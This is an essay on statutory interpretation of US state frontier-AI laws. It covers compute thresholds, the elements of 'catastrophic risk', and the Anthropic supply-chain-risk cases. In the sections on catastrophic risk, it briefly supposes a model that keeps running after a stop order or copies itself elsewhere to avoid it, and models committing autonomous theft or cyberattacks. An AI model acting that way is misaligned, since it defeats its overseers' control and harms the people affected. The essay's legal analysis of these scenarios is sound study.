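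It's less clear whether the half-trained model counts as a frontier model for other purposes. If someone steals its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and a person dies as a result, the company has to report a critical safety incident only if the model is a frontier model. The canon that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a statute favors reporting, but the model's training has still used well under 10^26 operations.

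The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word. The web text prints the threshold as "10º26", with an ordinal sign in place of an exponent. Courts correct such obvious slips, and no other reading makes sense. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the threshold definitions in all three states "materially identical". That is fair for "frontier model" but less so for "frontier developer". The engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power, and it doesn't mention computing power the person intends to use. A developer in Illinois could use Thomas's argument about omitted words, though "initiates" would then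 have almost no effect.

### Where 10^26 came from

California took its threshold, including the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order defined "dual-use foundation model" twice. The first definition described a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The second, which was to apply until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were primarily biological sequences. The most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the order set the general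 threshold just above them.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it now matters only as drafting history. That history could give the company with the DNA model some help. The order set a separate, much lower threshold for biological models, and California's legislators did not copy it, which suggests that they were not targeting specialized biological models. They may also not have thought about it.

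Courts could also look for clues in California's earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. One version covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final version dropped this test and added a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million. SB 53 has neither test. It would therefore be hard for a developer to argue that a model is exempt because it cost less than $100 million, or for the state to argue that a model trained with fewer operations is covered because it performs as well. Inferences from a different bill are weak evidence, but these match the plain words of SB 53.

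New York's record is more direct because its legislators rewrote the definition after enacting it. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also had a $100 million cost test, and it covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which one model learns from another's outputs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed both. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

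States differ in how much judges can use such material. California courts generally turn to it when a statute's words allow more than one reasonable reading. In New York, under *Riley v. County of Broome* (2000), judges may consider it even if the words are clear. Judges in either state need to use it carefully. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, for example, describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and leaves out the serious injuries that the act also covers. Such a summary is better evidence of a bill's general aim than of what any one word means.

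### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes:

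6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is 10 percent below the threshold of 10^26. If the developer then uses 2 × 10^25 more operations for fine-tuning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, possibly months after its first release.

The formula is only an estimate, and the computers may perform many more operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Doing this throughout training raises the count from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight, which brings the same model to 1.2 × 10^26 operations before any fine-tuning. The plain meaning of "trained using" seems to cover every operation the computers performed. A developer could answer, citing *Corning*, that engineers customarily leave out the repeated work and that legislators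 adopted this custom when they adopted the engineers' unit. Experts could testify about the custom, but the judge would decide whether the legislature had adopted it, so a cautious developer would use the higher count.

SB 53's publishing and reporting duties don't include keeping a log of operations, so if nobody kept a count, the Attorney General might have to reconstruct the total from the hardware. Suppose a company ran 20,000 chips for 150 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26. At 35 percent it is about 9.1 × 10^25, and the model isn't covered. A penalty case could depend on that five-point difference. The judge or jury would have to decide it as a question of fact, and the state would normally have the burden of proof. The legislators seem to have anticipated the problem, since they told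 the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

### Synthetic data, distillation and merged models

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Suppose an existing model with 500 billion parameters generated 20 trillion of the 30 trillion tokens in the example above. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic text took 2 × 10^25 operations. Adding those operations to the training run's total gives 1.1 × 10^26.

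The state could reasonably argue for adding them. The legislators wrote that the count "shall include" certain items, which usually means that the list isn't complete, and the developer may have produced the text only for training. But every item on the list is something a developer does to a model, while writing text prepares data. I think the developer has the better argument, particularly if it used the same text to train several models.

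In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates its own attempts as part of training. The legislators listed reinforcement learning by name, so those attempts almost certainly count toward the total. Two developers could therefore generate the same amount of text and get different totals, depending on whether they generated it before or during training.

Distillation is an easier case. Suppose a "student" model with 50 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens generated by a 500-billion-parameter "teacher". Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 operations and generating the text takes 10^25, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25. The state could exceed 10^26 only by adding the operations used to train the teacher. The definition gives little support for adding them, because the student is a new model, not a modification of the teacher. In New York, the deletion of the distillation clause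 also helps the developer, but it isn't conclusive, since the legislators replaced the whole definition to match California's and may not have considered distillation separately.

A developer could unexpectedly create a frontier model by merging two models that each fall below the threshold. Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes two copies of it, one for coding and one for medicine, with 1.5 × 10^25 operations each. Each copy has a total of 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The company then averages the two sets of weights into one model, which takes almost no computing. But both rounds of fine-tuning contributed to the merged model, and the definition counts "any" fine-tuning of a preceding foundation model. The total is therefore 1.1 × 10^26, which probably makes the merged model a frontier model.

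The most awkward case arises when one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another uses 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it. The result looks like a frontier model, but it may have no frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. The state could reply that the threshold expressly counts the original training run, whoever carried it out. This argument seems weaker than one based on the plain words "the person has used", though it might do better in Illinois, where the engrossed bill doesn't contain those words. Cooley sensibly advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered.

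### "Frontier model" with no definition

These disputes are narrow because the legislatures used a number to define the term. By contrast, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, uses "frontier models" without defining it. The order also provides for a category of "covered frontier models", and the Director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, using a classified process that tests their cyber capabilities. Courts will rarely have to interpret either phrase, because the order sets up a voluntary program and creates no rights enforceable against the government.

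A statute written that way would be much harder to interpret. Suppose Congress required companies to notify the government before releasing "a frontier model" and did not define the term. A dictionary would be little help, so the judge would turn to trade usage. One expert might testify that the term means the few most capable models at any given time. Another might cite the three state laws and testify that it means any model above 10^26 operations. The produce traders in *Nix* gave the disputed words no special meaning, and the job evaluators in *Corning* had a settled one. AI engineers use "frontier model" in a special sense but have not agreed on its definition.

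Under the first expert's definition, a model could be a frontier model in March but not in September, even if neither the model nor the statute had changed. A judge would probably hold that the statute covers the few strongest models at the time of release, because every proposed definition includes them. The judge would probably leave the next tier for a later case, as Gorsuch did with the less complete gun kits.

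## Reading a risk term: catastrophic risk

A court can decide whether a model is a frontier model by counting operations, even if the counting is difficult. "Catastrophic risk" is harder to apply because California's definition gives numbers for the size of a possible disaster, 50 people and $1 billion, but no number for how likely the disaster has to be.

Most of SB 53's important duties depend on the term. In AGORA's copy of the act, a large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

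### The parts of the definition

The codified text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, is a single long sentence followed by three exclusions. This table splits the sentence into its parts.

| Part | Kind of test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A "foreseeable and material risk" | Standard | How likely, over what period, and in whose judgment |
| that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model | Mostly undefined; the act defines only "deploy" | Little |
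| will "materially contribute" | Standard | How large the model's part must be |
| to death of or serious injury to more than 50 people | Number, plus the undefined "serious injury" | Whether psychiatric harm counts |
| or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Number; "property" may be tangible or intangible | Whether lost income counts |
| arising from a "single incident" | Undefined | When many small harms make one incident |
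| in which the model gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Standard | Which expert |
| or commits a cyberattack or a listed crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Crimes defined in other laws; the rest undefined | What a cyberattack is, and whose oversight matters |
| or evades the control of its developer or user | Undefined | Whether a malfunction is enough |

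### Fifty-one people or a billion dollars

The dead and the seriously injured probably count together toward "more than 50 people," because the legislators set one number for both, so a risk of 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would qualify. Casualties and property damage don't combine, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage would meet neither threshold.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury" without specifying that the injury must be physical. By contrast, its rule on urgent warnings covers an imminent risk of "serious physical injury", and parts of its list of reportable incidents require "bodily injury". If legislators intended the difference, lasting psychiatric illness arguably counts as a serious injury.

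New York's original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm", which required death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damages. The March 2026 amendments replaced it with California's formula. A court would therefore reject a New York developer's argument that legislators meant a threshold of 100 people.

Because property can be intangible, stolen cryptocurrency and destroyed data both count as lost or damaged property. Lost income is a harder question, and a court could rule either way. Suppose a cyberattack closes several ports for a week and costs shippers $3 billion, but destroys no equipment or files. A developer would cite *Another Planet Entertainment v. Vigilant Insurance* (2024), in which the California Supreme Court held that the presence of the COVID-19 virus generally isn't "direct physical loss or damage" to property under an insurance policy. The state would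 answer that SB 53 doesn't contain the word "physical" and that the ports lost the use of their property for a week.

A fall in share prices doesn't count, however large. This rule is easy to miss because it isn't in the definitions section. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators two days before the session ended, lists the rule among the exemptions added to address opponents' concerns.

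The phrase "single incident" could decide a case about theft. Suppose a model working alone takes $2,000 from each of 600,000 bank accounts over a month, totaling $1.2 billion. Insurance lawyers have argued for decades over how to count such losses, because policies often set a limit or a deductible for each "occurrence". After September 11, 2001, juries reached different answers on whether the attack on the World Trade Center was one occurrence or two, depending on which policy wording applied. In a closer precedent, *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a California appeals court held that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel could count as one loss if they were part of one organized scheme. Under that approach, the model's thefts would be a single incident if they were part of one plan or followed from one instruction.

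A plaintiff might argue that the phrase limits only the property damage, which comes right before it in the sentence. Then 51 deaths from 51 unrelated conversations with a chatbot could qualify. But the list of things the model must do is attached to the same phrase. If the phrase didn't apply to deaths, neither would the list, and the definition would cover every way a model might contribute to 51 deaths. A court would almost certainly apply both the phrase and the list to deaths as well as property damage.

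### What the model has to do

The weapons clause requires "expert-level assistance". This probably excludes help that any competent biology student could give, though experts differ widely, and someone with a doctorate in virology may not know how to release a pathogen. The first exclusion narrows the clause further by leaving out risks from information that anyone could find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model. It covers a model that repeats a published protocol, but probably not one that combines 200 papers into a working protocol and corrects the user's mistakes, since nobody had published the material in that form.

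Oddly, the clause on autonomous conduct doesn't seem to apply if a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid and checks every step, because the model then has close human oversight. It does apply if the criminal types one instruction and leaves the model unsupervised. The state could argue that oversight is "meaningful" only if the human is trying to prevent harm, but the legislators didn't specify whose oversight counts, whereas in the next clause, on evasion, they named the developer and the user as the people whose control matters. The simpler reading is that they treated attacks under a human's close direction as the human's own conduct.

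The act does not define "cyberattack." A court would probably start with the ordinary meaning, an attempt to break into, damage or disable a computer system, and look to the state's computer crime law for guidance. Because the act lists "cyberattack" separately from the crimes it names, an attack might qualify even if a human doing the same thing would have lacked criminal intent.

The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, and the test is whether the conduct would have been one of them "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Most of these crimes depend on a state of mind. Theft generally requires intent to keep what one takes, and murder requires malice, which in California can include conscious disregard for life. A judge can't easily find malice in a model, so the most workable approach is to ask what a jury would infer about a person who took the same steps with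 the same information.

SB 53's list of crimes doesn't include manslaughter. If a model controlled hospital infusion pumps and carelessly gave 60 patients a fatal dose, a human who did the same might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter but not murder. The risk of such an event isn't a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 unless the model had also evaded someone's control. New York's original bill would have covered more because it included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence.

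Assault means different things in different states, so a state that copies the word does not also adopt California's law of assault. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone, and recklessness isn't enough. In New York, recklessly causing an injury can be assault. In Illinois, making someone reasonably fear being struck is enough. These differences will seldom matter when at least 51 people are dead or seriously hurt, but a model that injures 60 people in a way that would be reckless for a human could be a catastrophic risk in New York and not in California.

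Of the two other exclusions, one removes lawful activity of the federal government, so the risk from a lawful military strike planned with a model doesn't count, but it wouldn't cover a state police force. The other removes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This adds almost nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

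### Supply chain risk

No court had interpreted "catastrophic risk" in these laws by December 2026. But two courts interpreted another statutory risk term that year in disputes over an AI company, and reached opposite results on much the same facts.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

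One statute defines the term as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She read the words as aimed at covert acts and hacks. She reasoned that a company that openly insists on contract terms isn't an adversary, even if its stubbornness makes the department distrust it. She cited a 2010 Senate report about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and added that the designation would fail even with "maximum deference" to the department. She also ruled against the government on several other grounds, including retaliation for speech.

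The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate how it works. On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin had looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using an ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly on a fix.

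Anthropic argued that the 2018 definition requires ill intent. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, the majority read "manipulate" in a dictionary sense, as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow. On that reading, what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, using the same rules of construction along with legislative history to conclude that Congress meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception.

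Differences in wording explain part of the conflict between the courts. "Any person" is wider than "an adversary", and "manipulate" is more neutral than "subvert". But Henderson and Katsas read the same words and disagreed about how much the sinister words early in the list should affect the meaning of the general one at the end. Both readings have some support in the text. "Sabotage" implies a hostile purpose, but Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, which suggests that the others don't require malice.

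The majority's reading may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a narrower law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will likely take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

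The same disagreement could arise over "evading the control" of a developer or user. Suppose a software fault keeps a model running after an operator orders it to stop. The developer would argue, as Henderson might, that "evading" implies a purpose, and could add that the legislators used a broader phrase, "loss of control", in the act's list of reportable incidents. The state would argue that only the model's behavior matters. It could also cite the act's findings, in which the legislators described catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gave loss of control as an example. The developer seems to have a slightly stronger case when the cause is a plain fault, because the word "evading" should count for more than the findings. Its case would be much weaker if the model had copied itself elsewhere to avoid the order.

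Neither court set a numerical threshold for "risk". The majority thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin looked for an "articulable basis" to suspect sabotage and found none. Both statutes concern what someone "may" do, which is a low standard. California's law, by contrast, requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model "will" materially contribute to the harm.

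### Borrowing a federal definition

A lawyer interpreting "catastrophic risk" might turn to federal statutes that define a similar term. The closest is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Department of Homeland Security to assess such risks, including those from AI. The act defines a "global catastrophic risk" as a risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It also defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster with "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage", mass evacuations, or severe disruption in an area. Congress had used a very similar definition in 2006, when it rewrote emergency management law after Hurricane Katrina.

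These federal definitions describe much larger events than SB 53 does. An attack that kills 60 people doesn't set back civilization. And $1 billion of damage isn't extraordinary by federal standards, since the government's weather agency counted 28 weather and climate disasters of at least that size in the United States in 2023. A developer might therefore prefer the federal definitions, but a court reading SB 53 would almost certainly refuse to apply them, because the legislators wrote their own thresholds.

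SB 53 also shows where the legislature wanted federal definitions to matter. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations must align "frontier model" and the two developer terms with federal definitions where that fits the act's purposes, but they don't cover "catastrophic risk".

The 2022 Act would matter more if Congress itself passed a law about "catastrophic risk" from AI and left the term undefined, because a federal judge would then have a recent definition from the same legislature. The government would still have a good argument for a lower threshold, since the new law would omit the word "global."

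### Foreseeable risks and material contributions

In ordinary negligence law, a risk can be foreseeable without being probable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1983), a man in a Los Angeles phone booth saw a car coming at him and couldn't get the door open in time. A car had hit a booth in the same place less than two years earlier. The California Supreme Court let his case go forward and described a foreseeable risk as one likely enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take account of it in practical conduct.

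By that standard, many AI risks are foreseeable. Developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons or hack autonomously, which is good evidence that thoughtful people in the industry take account of both risks. Declining to test for a risk wouldn't make it unforeseeable, because the standard is what a reasonable developer would foresee. "Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody had reason to imagine, and perhaps those that only a few writers have imagined without evidence.

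"Materially contribute" concerns how much the model contributed to the harm. The nearest California rule is the "substantial factor" test for causation. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), a case about asbestos and lung cancer, the California Supreme Court described that test as fairly broad, requiring only that a contribution be more than negligible or theoretical. The attorney general would want courts to apply the same rule to SB 53. A developer would reply that the legislature would have written "substantial factor" if it had wanted that test.

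Suppose a terrorist needs 20 steps to make a weapon and a model helps with one of them. The model's contribution is material on any view if earlier attempts had failed at that step, but probably not if the terrorist could have solved it in an afternoon at a library. The hard cases are those in which the model saves several months. New York's original wording required that the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm. A model can contribute to an attack without enabling it, so the change to California's phrase probably widened New York's law.

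### How likely is "material"?

The remaining adjective, "material," matters most. "Foreseeable" already covers many unlikely events, so "material" has to exclude some of them or it would be redundant. Courts have dealt with comparable words in three areas of law, none of which provides a fixed number.

The best-known example is the *Benzene* case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. It assumed that no level was known to be safe. The Supreme Court set the rule aside. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices, reasoned that a workplace can be "safe" without being risk-free, and that the agency first had to find a "significant" risk at the existing level. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer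 from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapors significant.

Stevens did not say where between those figures a risk becomes significant, and he wrote that his test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". The agency could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, but it had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. A California judge could treat a penalty case the same way by requiring the state to prove that a material risk probably existed, even though the disaster itself was improbable.

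Stevens's figures don't transfer directly, because they are odds for one exposed person. A 1 percent yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, spread over California's 39 million residents, gives each resident odds of about one in four million. If the same risk is spread over the whole world, the odds are close to the one in a billion that he called clearly insignificant. Per-person odds can't be the measure under SB 53, because the statute counts deaths in a single incident, regardless of how many other people were never in danger.

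The Toxic Substances Control Act shows how much the meaning of an adjective depends on the text around it. The statute lets the EPA restrict chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk". In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court read that phrase to require weighing costs against benefits. It threw out most of a ban on asbestos products and objected to spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life. In 2016 Congress kept the phrase but told the agency to judge a chemical's risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors".

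Judge Edward Chen, a trial judge, applied the amended version in *Food & Water Watch v. EPA* (2024), a case about fluoride in drinking water. He compared the concentration he considered hazardous even on a cautious estimate, 4 milligrams per liter, with the usual American level of 0.7. The agency's own practice called for a tenfold margin, which would have meant a limit of 0.4. Because the usual level was higher, he found an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children, without estimating the probability that any child would be harmed. The ruling binds no other court, and the agency appealed. But a court reading SB 53 could also judge a risk without a probability, by asking how close a model came in tests to giving expert-level help with a weapon and whether the developer had left a sensible margin.

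In SB 53's findings, the legislators wrote that policy should balance the technology's benefits against "the potential for material risks", so they seem to have considered a risk material before anyone weighs it against benefits. This is evidence against the cost-benefit reading, under which a developer could argue that a model's medical discoveries make its risks immaterial.

Securities law offers the closest match in wording. A company mustn't mislead investors about material facts, and a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company denied three times that it was discussing a merger while the talks were under way. The Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A merger is so important to a small company that talks can be material well before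 a deal is likely. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court held that reports of people losing their sense of smell after using a cold remedy could be material even if too few to be statistically significant.

### A 1 percent and a 0.01 percent chance

Suppose a developer estimates that one model has a 1 percent chance each year of materially contributing to an incident that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 0.01 percent chance. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 10 expected deaths a year for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

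To compare the two readings, suppose a judge would consider a 0.1 percent yearly chance of the smallest covered event, 51 deaths, barely material. If materiality depends only on probability, the cutoff is a 0.1 percent yearly chance for every event. If it also depends on magnitude, the cutoff is 0.1 percent of 51, or 0.051 expected deaths a year.

| Yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | Probability only | Probability times magnitude |
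|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of 51 deaths | 0.051 | Just material | Just material |
| 1% chance of 1,000 deaths | 10 | Material | Material |
| 0.01% chance of 1,000 deaths | 0.1 | Not material | Material |

The two readings give different answers only for the second model, with its 0.01 percent risk, and only if the judge's starting point lies between 0.01 percent and about 0.2 percent. If the judge started at 1 percent, for example, the second cutoff would be 0.51 expected deaths, and that risk would fall short on both readings.

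The result also depends on the period over which the risk is measured, which the legislators didn't specify. A yearly risk of 0.01 percent adds up to about 0.1 percent over ten years, which meets the first cutoff. A developer would therefore want the judge to consider a single year, while the state would want the judge to consider the model's whole working life.

The text favors counting the magnitude of a harm when deciding whether a risk is "material". Lawyers ordinarily use that word for what a reasonable person would consider important, which includes how bad an event would be. The act's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements echoes securities law. The legislators also wrote that safety depends on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The duties attached to "catastrophic risk" are mostly to plan, assess and disclose, which are reasonable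 to ask of a company that faces a small chance of a very large disaster.

There are two serious objections to multiplying probability by magnitude. First, the legislators already accounted for magnitude by setting thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so "material" may refer to probability, and a judge who multiplies would count magnitude twice. Second, multiplication sets no minimum probability. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing all eight billion people gives 8 expected deaths, nearly as many as the 1 percent risk in the table. If that were enough, developers would have to treat almost any extinction scenario as a catastrophic risk. Such a sweeping duty doesn't fit the Assembly committee's description of the bill as "very light-touch".

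The word "foreseeable" partly answers the second objection, because a scenario with no evidence behind it isn't foreseeable, so there is no need to multiply its probability by its magnitude. The first objection is harder to answer, but a threshold for the smallest event worth regulating doesn't imply that every larger event should count the same. Few people would be equally concerned about a 0.01 percent chance of 51 deaths and a 0.01 percent chance of a million. A judge would probably let greater magnitude lower the required probability without calculating an exact product, much as courts do in securities cases.

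The choice of reading would matter most if the developer of the second model announced that the model posed no catastrophic risk. That statement is true on the probability-only reading but may be false on the other. SB 53 excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that had recorded its estimate and its reasons would have a decent defense. The developer would be safer still if it published the 0.01 percent figure and let readers judge whether the risk is material.

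## What weight a federal agency's reading now carries

A federal agency could settle how likely a disaster must be for its risk to count as "material" only under a federal statute that gave the agency that power. Congress has passed no such statute for frontier AI. Federal agencies' readings still matter because several agencies already apply older statutes to AI companies, and lawyers in a state case may cite those readings as evidence of what a technical word means.

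Loper Bright left agencies more influence than its most quoted lines suggest. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency "a degree of discretion". Congress may do this by expressly delegating the power to define a term, by telling the agency to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or by using a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that "leaves agencies with flexibility". The judge decides whether Congress delegated any discretion and what its limits are. Within those limits, the judge asks only whether the agency reached its decision through sensible reasoning.

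*Discretion Is Not (Chevron) Deference* (Goodson 2024) treats the discretion a statute delegates to an agency as different in kind from Chevron deference. Judges now have to find that delegation in the statute, and an ambiguity isn't enough.

### Power to define a term

One of Roberts's examples involves the risk term "substantial safety hazard". Congress requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create such a hazard, and it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define the phrase by regulation. The commission defined it as a loss of a safety function that causes a major reduction in the public's protection. A judge would have to accept that definition if it was reasonable, even if the judge could think of a better one. If Congress enacted California's definition of catastrophic risk and told the Secretary of Commerce to define "material", the Secretary could decide whether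 a 0.01 percent yearly chance of 1,000 deaths counts as material.

*Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024) shows how courts review the use of this kind of power. Federal law requires overtime pay but exempts people who work in an executive, administrative or professional capacity. Congress told the Secretary of Labor to define and delimit those terms. In 2019 the Labor Department raised the minimum salary for the exemption from $455 to $684 a week. A Texas restaurant owner argued that the exemption depends on what people do at work, so the department couldn't use a minimum salary at all.

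The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the rule. It found that Congress had expressly delegated authority to the agency and that salary was a fair proxy for the kinds of job Congress had described. But it warned that an agency has no power to replace the statutory term, and that it does so if its proxy often produces different results from Congress's own test. Two months later, a federal trial judge in Texas struck down a newer rule that would have raised the minimum to $1,128 a week, because at that level the salary test would have displaced the duties test for many workers.

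Training compute is also a proxy. Suppose Congress described frontier models as those with the most dangerous capabilities and told an agency to define the term. The agency could probably use a threshold of 10^26 operations as long as the models above it were the dangerous ones. If hundreds of mediocre models later passed the threshold, a developer could cite *Mayfield* and argue that the agency had replaced Congress's term with its own.

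Most agencies have only a general power to make the rules they need to carry out a statute. Legal Planet (2024) gives the example of the Clean Air Act. Defining the act's terms seems reasonably necessary to the EPA's work, but it isn't clear that courts will consider such a general clause explicit enough. *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'* (Shaw, 2026) quotes remarks from a January conference by Jud Judkins, a tax lawyer who thought a general grant was insufficient unless Congress also gave the agency some discretion.

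### Details and flexible words

The argument over flexible words also arises in the herring boat observer cases, because Congress allowed fishery plans to include measures "necessary and appropriate" for conservation. After the Supreme Court sent both cases back, the trial judge in the Rhode Island case upheld the rule again in 2025, reading those words as a grant of discretion. An opinion article in The Hill describes this as the government's new approach, in which it argues that Congress delegated the question because it can no longer claim deference. Mulvey, who represents the fishing companies in the other case, and Pepson think courts handling these remands risk confusing how far an agency's power extends, which is a question of law, with how well the agency used it.

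A phrase can be vague without giving an agency any discretion. In *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland* (2024), a man facing deportation could stay only if his removal would cause a close relative "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". Judge Amul Thapar of the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, wrote that Congress only "occasionally" delegates discretion, and does so "expressly and explicitly" (quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *Can There Still Be "Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright"?*). He found no delegation in the hardship phrase and interpreted it himself, though the government still won.

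A federal court would probably treat "foreseeable and material risk" the same way. The words are vague, but they would be part of a definition, whereas "appropriate" usually appears in an instruction to an agency to do what it thinks best.

The same court's net neutrality ruling, *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), concerned a technical term. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can regulate a "telecommunications service" much as it regulates a phone company, but it has far less power over an "information service". It classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, as an information service in 2018, and as a telecommunications service again in 2024. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the 2015 and 2018 classifications under Chevron. The Sixth Circuit read the statutory definitions for itself, held that broadband companies offer an information service, and set aside the 2024 order. A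 new administration can't reverse that reading just by adopting a different one, as the EPA did with the bubble.

### Applying a word to the facts

Agencies keep more influence over how a word applies to particular facts. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of northeastern Utah. Federal law required a "detailed" statement of the project's environmental effects, and the responsible board produced one of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit found that it did not adequately address the effects of the extra drilling and refining the railway would bring.

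The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts review an agency's interpretation of a statute *de novo*, which answered one of the questions Loper Bright had left open. So a court decides for itself what "detailed" means. But which details a report on a particular railway needs is mostly a question of fact, and Kavanaugh wrote that courts must give the agency substantial deference on such questions.

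A unanimous Court made a similar distinction in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), an asylum case. Nobody disputed that a Salvadoran man and his family had been threatened, but the parties disagreed about whether the threats amounted to "persecution". The Court held that judges must accept the immigration agency's answer unless the evidence would compel any reasonable person to disagree. That ruling rested on the immigration statute's own standard of review, so it doesn't automatically apply to other agencies.

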